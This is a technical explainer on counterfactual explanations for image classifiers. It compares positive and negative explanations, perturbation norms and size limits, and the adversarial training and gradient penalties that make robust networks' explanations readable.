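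A three-pixel image shows how large the difference can be. Each pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and controls the logit of a different class, which changes by 10 per unit of brightness. The target class starts with a score of 0.50, rival A with 0.30 and rival B with 0.20. The perturbation can have an L2 norm of at most 0.3.

| Goal | Change to target's pixel | Change to A's pixel | Change to B's pixel | Scores: target, A, B |
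|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Raise the target's score | +0.245 | −0.133 | −0.111 | 0.976, 0.013, 0.011 |
| Lower the target's score | −0.223 | +0.200 | +0.023 | 0.021, 0.879, 0.100 |
| Lower the target's logit | −0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.047, 0.572, 0.381 |

The positive explanation darkens the two rivals' pixels by similar amounts. The negative explanation brightens A's pixel almost as much as it darkens the target's, and barely changes B's. The logits in this example are linear in the pixels, so the difference between the two explanations comes entirely from the softmax function. In a real network, the logits are nonlinear too, which is another source of difference.

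A rival does not always matter this much. In the 1,000-class softmax example from Woods and colleagues, raising a rival's logit from 0 to 6.2 cut the target's score only from 4.3% to 2.9%. Lowering the target's own logit by 0.4 would have had the same effect, so raising a rival that starts with almost no score is an inefficient way to lower the target's. It becomes efficient when the rival already has a substantial score, or when the pixels that support the target also suppress the rival. Cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 are a likely case, since Woods and colleagues say networks often confuse them.

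This would explain why the sandwich became rounder. If "donut" also had a high score, the search could lower the "sandwich" score by adding roundness, even though being round does not make something less of a sandwich. A viewer could check this if they knew the "donut" score before and after the change.

The formula also allows another reading of the cat's missing face, which may have been evidence for "cat" but stronger evidence for another class. Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.05 for everything else, and that erasing the face lowers the logit for "cat" by 1 and the logit for "dog" by 2. The score for "cat" then rises from 0.50 to 0.62. So a feature erased in a positive explanation need not have lowered the target class's own logit.

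With only two classes, one score is always 1 minus the other, so a negative explanation for one class is a positive explanation for the other. This applies to the lung X-rays in the 2019 paper, where the classes were "nodule" and "no nodule".

### Lowering the logit instead

A program can ignore the rival classes by following the gradient of $y_t$ alone. In the three-pixel example, it then applies the whole perturbation to the target's pixel, and the scores of A and B stay in a ratio of three to two. The resulting image contains less of what supported the target class and nothing added to support a rival.

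The drawback, as Woods and colleagues note, is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the softmax scores unchanged. If reducing a photograph's contrast lowered every logit by 3, it would improve the logit search's objective without changing the classifier's confidence. Even in the three-pixel example, where the logits do not all shift by the same amount, the logit search leaves the target with a score of 0.047, more than twice the 0.021 that the score search reaches.

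Someone who wants to know what would make the classifier less confident should lower the class's score and record which other classes' scores rise. Lowering the logit instead may reveal more about which visible features supported the class, provided the score falls too.

A third option is to lower the gap between the target's logit and its strongest rival's, which makes the rival's role explicit. In the three-pixel example, this darkens the target's pixel by 0.212, brightens A's pixel by the same amount, and leaves the target with a score of 0.022.

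### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) use a gap of this kind in *Explanations based on the Missing*. Their method looks for "pertinent positives" and "pertinent negatives", terms from medicine and criminology that are easy to confuse with positive and negative explanations. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, but flu is likelier if the patient has no sputum or chills. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

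A pertinent positive is a minimal part of an image that is enough by itself for the classifier to give the same answer. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the answer, so it must be absent for the original answer to hold. For a handwritten 3, for example, the pertinent positive consists of some of its pixels, which still look like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

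To find a pertinent negative, their program solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot \max\Big\{ p_{t_0}(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t_0} p_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa \Big\} + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x + \delta - A(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2,$$

where δ may only add to the image. Here $t_0$ is the predicted class, and $p$ stands for either the logits or the softmax scores. The first term rewards a new class for overtaking the old one, up to a lead of κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, $A$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, which reconstructs unrealistic images badly. The constants $c$, β and γ set the balance. The problem for a pertinent positive is similar, except that δ is itself the image that the classifier sees, and may contain only what was already in the original.

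In this vocabulary, "negative" refers to the absence of a feature, not to a fall in the target class's score. Adding the line that turns a 3 into a 5 raises the score for "5", as a positive explanation for "5" would, and means "3" no longer has the highest score, as a negative explanation for "3" might. The method of Woods and colleagues has no counterpart to a pertinent positive, because finding one involves removing parts of a picture without trying to make the classifier more confident than κ requires.

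The method of Dhurandhar and colleagues also restricts each explanation to either additions or deletions, whereas a positive explanation for "cat" can darken a body and erase a face in the same picture. To separate the two operations, the method needs a definition of which pixel values count as nothing. For white digits on a black background, this value is black. For colour pictures, they propose the most common value, such as the median. This convention is much weaker for a photograph, where the most common colour may belong to the object.

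They also distinguish pertinent negatives from features that are present in the picture and count against the answer. They hold that someone who asks why the classifier chose a class mainly wants the evidence for it, and that evidence against it is secondary. Woods and colleagues interpret the cat's face as this kind of contrary evidence. A positive explanation shows it in the same picture as the missing features, so the viewer has to tell them apart.

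### Moving both ways by other means

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that moves a two-class classifier's score up or down in equal steps. The method fixes the change in the score and lets the size of the change in the image vary, which is the reverse of fixing ρ. An encoder turns the photograph into a compact code, and a generator turns that code and the desired score into a new photograph. The encoder and generator train against a third network, which learns to distinguish generated photographs from real ones.

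Their training enforces three requirements: the pictures must look real, the classifier's score must change by the requested amount, and the opposite request must restore the original. Neither the alternating loop nor projected gradient ascent has anything like the third requirement, so making a positive explanation and then lowering the score for the same class is not guaranteed to restore the original photograph.

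In chest X-rays, Singla and colleagues raised and lowered the score for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Average heart size rose with the requested score. Hearts grew in healthy X-rays pushed above 0.9 and shrank in diseased ones pushed below 0.1. The generator kept the shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with finer details such as the collarbones. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that the method finds only one way of switching the classifier's answer.

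Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, use words to describe the effect of lowering a class's score. They start from a correctly classified photograph and change it along the gradient that increases the loss for its true class. They don't choose a target class, so the image moves towards whichever other class is easiest to reach. A separate model then predicts attributes such as beak colour from the network's internal features, before and after the change. In one example, the prediction changes from "cardinal" to "pine grosbeak", and the attributes change from "crested head" and "red beak" to "plain head" and "black beak".

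Half of this description is about the rival, as expected from the softmax formula. The words also describe the network's internal features more reliably than they describe the visible picture. Gulshad and Smeulders used an object detector to locate the new attributes in images changed to fool an ordinary network. The detector often failed or marked the wrong place, because the attributes were not visible in the images. For example, "black tail" can be added to a bird's attribute list without any change that a person could see.

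### How much evidence there is for each direction

Woods and colleagues show far more positive explanations than negative ones. They include many pages of positive explanations for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Their only negative explanations are the two sandwich pictures and some lung X-rays. Woods and colleagues therefore base nearly everything they say about interpreting the images on positive explanations.

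Later work has mostly continued to raise the classifier's confidence in a class. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use an image generator to produce realistic pictures, again aiming for high confidence in a chosen class. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, only change scans from "healthy" to "diseased". They find explanations that mask parts of a scan less useful when the classifier has found no tumour, since there is no tumour to locate. Their method takes pixel values from similar scans that the classifier called diseased, and moves a small region of the healthy scan towards them until the classifier's answer changes. With two classes, this also lowers the confidence in "healthy", but it shows only what the appearance of disease adds, not what a diseased scan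 would have to lose for the classifier to call it healthy.

Some evidence suggests that lowering the classifier's prediction deserves more attention. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) encode a chest X-ray with an autoencoder, move the code in either direction along the gradient of the classifier's prediction, and join the decoded images into a short video. Earlier work had exaggerated the disease, but its signs seemed clearest to them when the video removed it, so they chose a range in which the prediction falls by 30% and rises by only 5%. This was their impression from watching the videos, and they report no measurement of the difference.

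Singla and colleagues compared upward and downward changes in an experiment about bias. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men, and another on photographs without that imbalance. They then used a trained generator to produce pictures with higher and lower "smiling" scores, and a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed. For the biased classifier, gender changed in 12% of the pictures when the score went up and in 35% when it went down, compared with 7% and 8% for the unbiased classifier. On these faces, someone who looked only at the upward changes would have seen about a third as many signs of the bias as someone who looked only at the downward ones. Because the pictures came from a generator, the result may not carry over to negative explanations made by following a robust classifier's gradient at a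 fixed size.

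## How should the size of the change be measured and chosen?

In a fixed-size search, the user has to choose the perturbation size ρ and how to measure it. Stopping at the decision boundary would avoid this choice, but the boundary is often so close to the photograph that no feature appears by the time the search reaches it.

### Why the decision boundary is a poor place to stop

Training a network to be robust moves its decision boundary away from the photograph, but usually not far enough to make the smallest decision-changing perturbation visible. Woods and colleagues looked for these perturbations on four CIFAR-10 networks and found that all but the few largest were mostly imperceptible, even on the most robust network. They estimate that people generally can't tell an RMSE of 0.013 from no change.

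The distance to the boundary also depends on which other classes the network can choose from. As a network gets better at recognising vehicles, its scores for "truck" and "automobile" may rise together, so a very small change to an image of a truck can still make "automobile" score higher. Without an "automobile" class, the same image might be much further from a boundary.

In the experiments of *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), changing only the classifier head, the last part of the network, which turns its internal features into class scores, altered the counterfactuals while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Two equally accurate classifiers may therefore need changes of very different sizes to flip their predictions for the same photograph. If the size is fixed, this difference shows up in the final score instead, where a viewer can read it.

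Much recent work still looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a counterfactual as a minimally changed image that would flip the decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same definition, but warns that the smallest such change to an image often doesn't show which features would have to differ.

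Another objection, from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *LeapFactual*, is that current methods rely too heavily on the learned boundary matching the true one. The objection matters if the altered picture is supposed to teach someone about a disease or serve as new training data, but it matters less to someone inspecting the classifier, who wants to know where the learned boundary is even if it is wrong.

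*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) proves that every decision-changing image within a given size limit lies in a shell around the original. The inner radius is the distance to the decision boundary, and the outer radius is the limit. For the earlier two-pixel classifier, the shell runs from an L2 norm of 0.1 to 0.141. If the limit is smaller than the distance to the boundary, no image within it changes the decision. A positive explanation still exists, but the change it shows raises the target class's score without making it the top class.

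### Converting between RMSE and L2

Papers on adversarial training usually report L2 norms, whereas Woods and colleagues report RMSE. Multiplying an RMSE by the square root of the number of input values gives the L2 norm. This factor is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for an ImageNet photograph, so the same RMSE corresponds to an L2 norm seven times as large on ImageNet.

| Where the size comes from | Input values | L2 norm | RMSE |
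|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training radius, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Main CIFAR-10 comparison, Boreiko and colleagues | 3,072 | 2.5 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 explanations, Woods and colleagues | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Initial training radius of the ImageNet network used by Boreiko and colleagues | 150,528 | 3 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet explanations on that network | 150,528 | 12 | 0.031 |
| An RMSE of 0.1 on ImageNet | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.1 |

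Explanations usually change an image by much more than the radius used in training. The change is 4 times the radius for the ImageNet network in the table, and 11 times for a CIFAR-10 network with the usual training radius and a ρ of 0.1. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 paper is an exception. Its training radius was nominally 0.1, although training reversed the direction of the perturbation whenever an image crossed the decision boundary. With the usual, smaller radius, training gives no direct assurance about how the scores behave at the size of the explanation.

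Multiplying the RMSE by 255 converts it to brightness steps, which are easier to picture. If a change affects all values equally, an RMSE of 0.1 shifts each by about 25 of the 255 steps, and an RMSE of 0.009 shifts each by about 2. The same RMSE allows much larger shifts when the change is confined to a small area. If only an 8-by-8 patch of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes, a sixteenth of its area, an RMSE of 0.1 over the whole photograph shifts each value in the patch by 0.4, or 102 steps. This is enough to repaint a small object, while the same RMSE spread over the whole photograph gives only a moderate tint or texture. The right size therefore depends on how much of the photograph has to change.

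### What appears as the limit grows

Woods and colleagues made positive explanations for one CIFAR-10 photograph of an animal's face, increasing the perturbation size ρ from 0 to 0.2. New features appeared as ρ increased, rather than the same change just getting stronger. With "dog" as the target class, a network trained only by adversarial training developed a small dog-like feature around the nostrils. Two networks whose training also penalised steep gradients changed the shading of the whole face, and a larger dog emerged from its left side. Woods and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned mainly from pictures of whole dogs. With "cat" as the target, the shading on the left turned into a cat, which they consider a likely reason for the confusion between the two classes.

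The uneven progress may arise because part of a feature has little effect on the score until the rest is present. The best image at a larger perturbation size also doesn't necessarily contain everything in the best image at a smaller size, because an entirely different change may work better at the larger size.

Class features can appear at sizes well below those Woods and colleagues used. Augustin and colleagues saw them once the change reached an L2 norm of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, this is an RMSE of 0.018, slightly above the 0.013 that Woods and colleagues considered indistinguishable from the original. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so these numbers only roughly indicate the size at which changes become visible.

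If the limit is too small, the search may be unable to produce the target class. Boreiko and colleagues could not turn a black-and-white football into a tennis ball even with an L1.5 norm of 100, twice their usual limit. (The L1.5 norm raises each entry's absolute value to the power 1.5, adds the results, and raises the total to the power 2/3.) Turning a white pixel pure yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0. A limit of 100 allows 1,000 such changes, enough for only 2% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

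In this case, the final score indicated a problem because it stayed below 80% at the largest budget, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more. But an incomplete change can still be informative. Changing a compass towards "digital watch" put digits on its face, although the object as a whole remained a compass.

If the limit is too large, the changed image may have little to do with the original photograph. It then shows what the classifier associates with the target class in general, but reveals little about what this photograph lacked. Boreiko and colleagues found that L2 changes towards "geyser" either showed no meaningful feature of a geyser or made the image very different from the original. In another example, the search could not fit a crutch into a seaside scene with a flagpole, so it placed a ghostly crutch over the pole.

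No single size avoids both problems for every picture. Boreiko and colleagues found that their standard budgets worked for most images, but some needed only a small change and others a large one in colour or shape. They recommend letting the user vary the size interactively, and where this is impossible they print a series of sizes. Readers can also see from the series whether the score rises before the features appear. Augustin and colleagues prefer a classifier whose confidence becomes high only after features of the target class are visible.

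### Comparing scores at equal size

A fixed size lets viewers compare target classes by their final scores, as with "truck" and "cat" on the cat photograph described earlier. If each search had stopped at a set score, the viewer would have had to compare the sizes of the two changes instead. With a rule of stopping at the decision boundary, the search for "cat" would have ended without changing the photograph, since the network already predicted that class.

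Two changes with equal RMSE can look different in size. Woods and colleagues point out that the explanation for "truck" added a great deal of detail, while the one for "cat" mainly made the animal's body much darker. RMSE measures only differences in brightness values, so darkening a large area can increase it as much as adding a whole new object. Perceptual distances are meant to correct this by comparing images on features that matter more to people.

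Comparing scores between classifiers requires another adjustment, because some classifiers are more confident than their accuracy justifies and others less. Boreiko and colleagues divide each classifier's logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that the scores match how often the classifier is right. For seven CIFAR-10 networks, the temperatures ranged from 0.42 to 1.31. If there are only two classes and their logits differ by 1, the higher class scores 0.73 before this correction and 0.92 after division by 0.42. Without the correction, a viewer could mistake a difference in confidence for a difference in how easily the image can be changed to the target class.

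### What each norm does to the picture

The choice of norm determines how the search distributes the change over the image. Suppose the scores responded linearly to the input values, with gradient $g$. Among all perturbations with the same L$p$ norm, for $p$ greater than 1, the one that raises the score most has entries of size

$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

as long as no value reaches 0 or 1. Under L2, the change is proportional to the gradient. Under L1.5, it is proportional to the gradient's square. Under L1, the search changes the value with the largest gradient as far as it can before it touches the next.

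In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient of the logit is (3, 4). The second pixel changes 1.33 times as much as the first under L2, and 1.78 times as much under L1.5. Under L1, only the second pixel changes. The difference between these norms matters far more in a photograph with more than 150,000 values, because many background values with weak gradients can together account for much of the change.

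Boreiko and colleagues compared the three norms on ImageNet using the budgets in the table below. The other columns follow from the definitions of the norms.

| Norm and budget | Values it can change all the way from 0 to 1 | Change per value if spread evenly | Change where the gradient is a tenth of the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 400 | 400 | 0.003 | None until stronger values reach their limits |
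| L1.5, 50 | 353 | 0.018 | A hundredth of the strongest change |
| L2, 12 | 144 | 0.031 | A tenth of the strongest change |

The images match this arithmetic. In the L2 images, the changes spread over the whole image, including background unrelated to the object. In the L1 images, single pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours. The L1.5 images fell in between, with changes mostly on the object but not confined to isolated pixels.

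Boreiko and colleagues measured how closely the changes matched the object in 2,048 photographs, each with a single object whose pixels annotators had marked. They took the pixels that accounted for 95% of each change, and divided the area these pixels shared with the object by the area that the two covered together. A perfect match would score 1. The averages were 0.05 for L1, 0.38 for L1.5 and 0.35 for L2. L1 scored low because its changes, though in the right place, covered very little of the object.

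The restriction can lower the final score, as it did when a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog, was changed towards "Pomeranian". The average distance between the change and the dog was 0.04 for L1, 2.85 for L1.5 and 77.82 for L2, while the final scores were 0.33, 0.94 and 0.99. The L1 change stayed on the dog but hardly made it a Pomeranian, while the L2 change reached the highest score by altering most of the background.

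A change outside the object can be legitimate. Boreiko and colleagues note that a good counterfactual may need to alter pixels beyond the object's outline, for example to make the object larger. The classifier may also use the background, and a norm that discourages weak, widespread changes could make this harder to see.

### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

No efficient projection is available for L1.5, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted the Frank–Wolfe method, which never leaves the permitted set, and named their version Auto-Frank-Wolfe. It repeats four operations:

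1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the logarithm of the target class's score at the current image $x_k$.
2. Pretend that the score is linear with this gradient, and find the best image $s_k$ in the whole permitted set. This image is the original plus a perturbation with entries
$$\delta_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\min\left\{ r_i,\; \left(\frac{|g_i|}{1.5\,\mu}\right)^{2} \right\}.$$
3. Move part of the way there, to $x_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,x_k + \gamma_k\, s_k$.
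4. At set checkpoints, reduce the later steps if progress has been poor.

In the second operation, $r_i$ is how far value $i$ of the original image can move in the direction of the gradient before it reaches 0 or 1. The program sets a single number μ for all values so that the perturbation uses the whole budget. If the budget is large enough to push every useful value to its limit, the program does that instead. Finding μ mainly requires sorting the values, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the image.

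The third operation makes a projection unnecessary. Both $x_k$ and $s_k$ have valid pixel values and lie within the budget. The permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so every weighted average of the two images is also permitted.

The step fraction is $\gamma_k = M/(2+\sqrt{k})$, where $M$ starts at 2, so the first step goes all the way to $s_0$. If $M$ stays at 2, the step at $k = 25$ covers 29% of the distance and the step at $k = 64$ covers 20%. The checkpoints use the same two tests of progress as Auto-PGD, but multiply $M$ by 0.75 where Auto-PGD halves its step size.

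Boreiko and colleagues compared this schedule with many fixed and steadily shrinking step sizes on ImageNet, using 25, 75 and 125 steps. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest average objective at 75 steps and the second highest at 25 and 125, without being tuned for each number of steps. Enforcing the pixel range within the second operation gave slightly better results than clipping afterwards. For L2, where a projection exists, Auto-PGD reached slightly higher scores, so the new method is mainly useful for norms that Auto-PGD can't handle.

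### Which norm viewers preferred

In a user study by Boreiko and colleagues, 18 machine-learning researchers viewed the L1, L1.5 and L2 versions of 94 photographs. The participants were volunteers who did not work on visual counterfactuals and had not seen the images or the methods before. For each photograph, they marked which versions looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could choose several versions or none.

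| Judgement | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

L1 came last on meaningfulness, realism and subtlety. L1.5 did better than L2 on realism (p = 0.02) and more clearly on subtlety (p = 0.00005), but their difference in meaningfulness could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The test treats the answers as independent, but each participant judged many images, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest, especially for realism.

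The sizes were also not exactly equal. Boreiko and colleagues chose budgets that gave high average scores and visible changes, and checked that they were comparable. The L1.5 images had an average L2 norm of 11.0, against a budget of 12 for the L2 images. This difference of about 8% may explain some of the advantage in subtlety. Participants called even the preferred norm's images realistic less than 40% of the time. In one of the worst cases, a change from "paddle" to "bearskin", no norm could produce the target class within its budget.

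The advantage of L1.5 also depends on the classifier. Boreiko and colleagues compared L1.5 with L2 using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. On the network from the user study, which they had fine-tuned to resist several kinds of perturbation, the average FID was 14.8 for L1.5 and 15.5 for L2. Before fine-tuning, when the network had been trained only against L2 perturbations, L2 did better, with 15.6 against 16.4 for L1.5.

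The best norm may also depend on the type of image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) found that an L4 norm, which spreads the change even more evenly than L2, gave the most realistic retinal counterfactuals when they used a robust classifier's gradients. They also note that earlier counterfactuals of this kind sometimes made a diseased retina look healthy to the classifier by covering its lesions with unnatural blood vessels. L1.5 is therefore a sensible first choice for photographs of objects, but someone working with other images should compare several norms.

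### How small should a counterfactual change be?

A "small" change can mean that the changed image is close to the original or that few things have changed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls these proximity and sparsity, and notes that the choice of distance strongly affects the results. A size limit controls proximity. The norm also influences sparsity, but only in how many individual colour values change, and people don't see a photograph as a list of colour values.

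*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead asks for few changes among features that a person could interpret, such as hair colour. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures this by passing both images through a separate network and comparing their features. If Δ is the difference between the two lists of $d$ features, the sparsity is

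$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 / \lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

The sparsity measure is 1 when a single feature changes and 0 when all features change equally. If the two four-value perturbations in the first section were differences in features, the concentrated one would score 0.6 and the evenly spread one 0. Darkening a cat's whole body might count as a sparse change by this measure, even though it alters thousands of pixels. The score depends on the separate network, which may not divide an image into the features a person would name.

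In *Counter-DECEIVR*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) argue that how small a change should be depends on the case. Their method explains deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. An image generator partly rebuilds a manipulated face while the detector's gradient steers the result towards "real". A single setting controls the strength of the edit.

They point out that neither a higher nor a lower score is always better on common measures of similarity. A perfect score means that nothing changed, while a very low one means that the edit destroyed the picture. Since any method can trade similarity for a greater effect on the detector, they vary the strength of each method and compare the resulting curves. They measure the effect by copying the changed pixels into the original, starting with those that changed most, and recording how soon the detector's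 scores shift. This measure runs from −1 to 1.

For one detector and dataset, an earlier method called DISC flipped every decision but scored only 0.189 on this measure, whereas Counter-DECEIVR flipped 99.8% and scored 0.815. A flipped decision is therefore weak evidence that the largest visible changes were responsible. The two methods had FIDs of 14.3 and 18.7. Both are within the range of 10 to 30, where Ntrougkas and colleagues found that edits were visible but did not change who the person appeared to be.

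Editing one face at a series of strengths shows how an edit can become too large. With no steering, the generator returned the original face and the detector's answer did not change. As the edit grew stronger, more of the face changed, until the person's glasses disappeared. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this loss to what the generator had learned about faces rather than to anything the detector had used as evidence.

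## Why does the method need a robust classifier?

A search that follows the classifier's own gradient has no image generator to make the result look realistic, so whether a person can recognise anything in the change depends on the classifier. Woods and colleagues made explanations at an RMSE of 0.15 for four CIFAR-10 networks that differ mainly in their training. The ordinary network's pictures look like static. Pictures from the network with adversarial training alone begin to show recognisable parts, but its "car" and "cat" pictures differ little. Pictures from the two networks whose training penalised steep gradients, one with adversarial training and one without, show clear features.

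High accuracy is not a substitute for robustness. Boreiko and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L2 norm of 2.5. The most accurate, at 97.4%, reached high confidence in the target class without any meaningful change to the picture. So did a network with 95.8% accuracy that was trained to handle common image corruptions but not adversarial examples.

A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose that in every real photograph both pixels have the same brightness, so all real images lie on a diagonal line. One classifier has weights (3.5, 3.5) and another has weights (−20, 27), with the same bias. Both pairs of weights add up to 7, so the two classifiers give every real image the same logit. They therefore have the same accuracy, and no test on real photographs can distinguish them. With a budget of 0.141, the best change for the first classifier is (0.1, 0.1), which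 raises the logit by 0.7 and produces another real image. The best change for the second is (−0.084, 0.114), which raises the logit by 4.75, almost seven times as much, and produces an image unlike any photograph.

### Training against the worst nearby image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss on labelled images as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss within a set distance of it:

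$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. With the cross-entropy loss, this is the same search as for a negative explanation of the true class, but with a much smaller size limit. The outer problem is to change the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label. Training alternates between the two problems for every batch of images.

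In the two-pixel case, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the correct class's logit by ε times the length of the weight vector. At ε = 0.1, the logit falls by 0.5 for the first classifier and by 3.4 for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours (3.5, 3.5), the shortest weight vector whose entries add up to 7.

For a deep network, the program can only approximate the worst perturbation. Woods and colleagues take seven gradient steps, each a seventh of the radius long, so every batch needs seven extra forward and backward passes. Their ImageNet networks took about a week to train without adversarial training and several weeks with it.

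The method assumes that no change within the radius turns the object into something else. This may be false at a large radius, in which case the network learns from wrong labels. To avoid this, Woods and colleagues also tried the variant mentioned earlier, which turns back whenever the image crosses the decision boundary. Its steps shrink from 25% of the radius to under 4%, so the search settles near that boundary. However, a training image that lies between two images of another class may end up with only a narrow region around it. At a nominal radius of 0.1, accuracy was 73.8%, or 84.4% when half of each batch consisted of unaltered images.

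### Penalising steep gradients

The second part of their training reduces the gradient directly. In the earlier weighted-sum argument, the effect of many tiny changes grows with the average size of the weights. In a real network, the gradient's entries correspond to those weights, so an attacker should need larger changes when the entries are smaller. For the ordinary ImageNet network described earlier, the same calculation gave a limit of 50.7 on the combined movement of the two logits, about twice what Woods and colleagues measured.

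For each training batch, the program picks one output class $v$ at random, computes the gradient of its logit with respect to all $N$ input values, and adds the average squared entry to the classification loss:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{\psi}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial y_v}{\partial x_j} \right)^2$$

The constant ψ sets the strength of the penalty. For the earlier two-pixel classifier with weights (3, 4), the penalty is 12.5ψ, and halving both weights would cut it to a quarter. Penalising all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once would require 1,000 extra backward passes per image. Penalising one randomly chosen class at a time still covers every class over the course of training. On CIFAR-10, drawing two, four or eight classes instead of one made almost no difference.

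A mild penalty did not reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scored 92.4% at ψ = 4, compared with 92.2% with no penalty. Stronger penalties did reduce accuracy. Because a good value of ψ is hard to guess, Woods and colleagues had the program adjust it until the classification loss on the training images reached a chosen target. Their two clearest CIFAR-10 networks used a target of 1.5.

That target, a cross-entropy of 1.5, corresponds to a typical score of only 0.22 for the correct class, where guessing would give 0.10. The low scores for the dog labelled "frog" may therefore be partly due to the network rarely being confident about any image, as well as to the photograph being unusual. Robust networks are generally less confident than ordinary ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives typical scores of 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10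 images, against 95% or more for many ordinary networks.

Training with the penalty means differentiating the gradient a second time, which is awkward with the usual building block of these networks. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Woods and colleagues replaced it with a version that bends gradually:

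$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0 \\ x^2 & 0 \le x < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ x - \tfrac{1}{4} & x \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The smoother unit's slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½. At a very strong penalty (ψ = 12,000), this unit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0%.

### Earlier gradient penalties

Woods and colleagues call their penalty novel, but they do not cite the earliest related work. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the idea to Drucker and Le Cun, who in the early 1990s trained networks to minimise both the loss and its rate of change with respect to the input. They called this double backpropagation and aimed to improve accuracy on new data. As *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) explains, one pass computes the gradient with respect to the input, and a second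 differentiates the resulting penalty with respect to the weights. That paper replaces the second pass with an estimate based on the change in loss over a short step, which takes less computation.

Researchers had already connected the penalty with explanation. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports Ross and Doshi-Velez's finding that double backpropagation made adversarial changes more visible, which helped people understand how the output depended on the input. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) treats the penalty as a constraint on the network's saliency map, a picture of its input gradient.

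The closest forerunner is *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), which penalises the gradient of each output instead of the gradient of the loss. It uses absolute values where Woods and colleagues use squares. Woods and colleagues seem to add the random choice of output, the smoother unit, the automatic setting of the penalty's strength and, most importantly, the use of the resulting networks to make explanations of a fixed size.

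### Why the two kinds of training work together

When the perturbation radius ε is very small, a gradient penalty and adversarial training are nearly equivalent. The largest loss within ε of an image is approximately the loss at the image plus ε times the length of the loss gradient there, so reducing one reduces the other. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) credits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues with proving that double backpropagation is equivalent to adversarial training with L2 perturbations.

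At larger distances, the gradient penalty and adversarial training have different effects. For example, a logit might depend on a single pixel, staying flat up to a brightness of 0.51 and then falling by 50 per unit of brightness. At a training image with brightness 0.50, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet raising the brightness to 0.55 lowers the logit by 2. ReLU networks can have such sharp drops right next to any training image. Adversarial training searches for them by evaluating the loss at the worst point it can find nearby. The penalty, however, acts on every output and in every direction from the image, including directions that adversarial training's seven-step search never takes.

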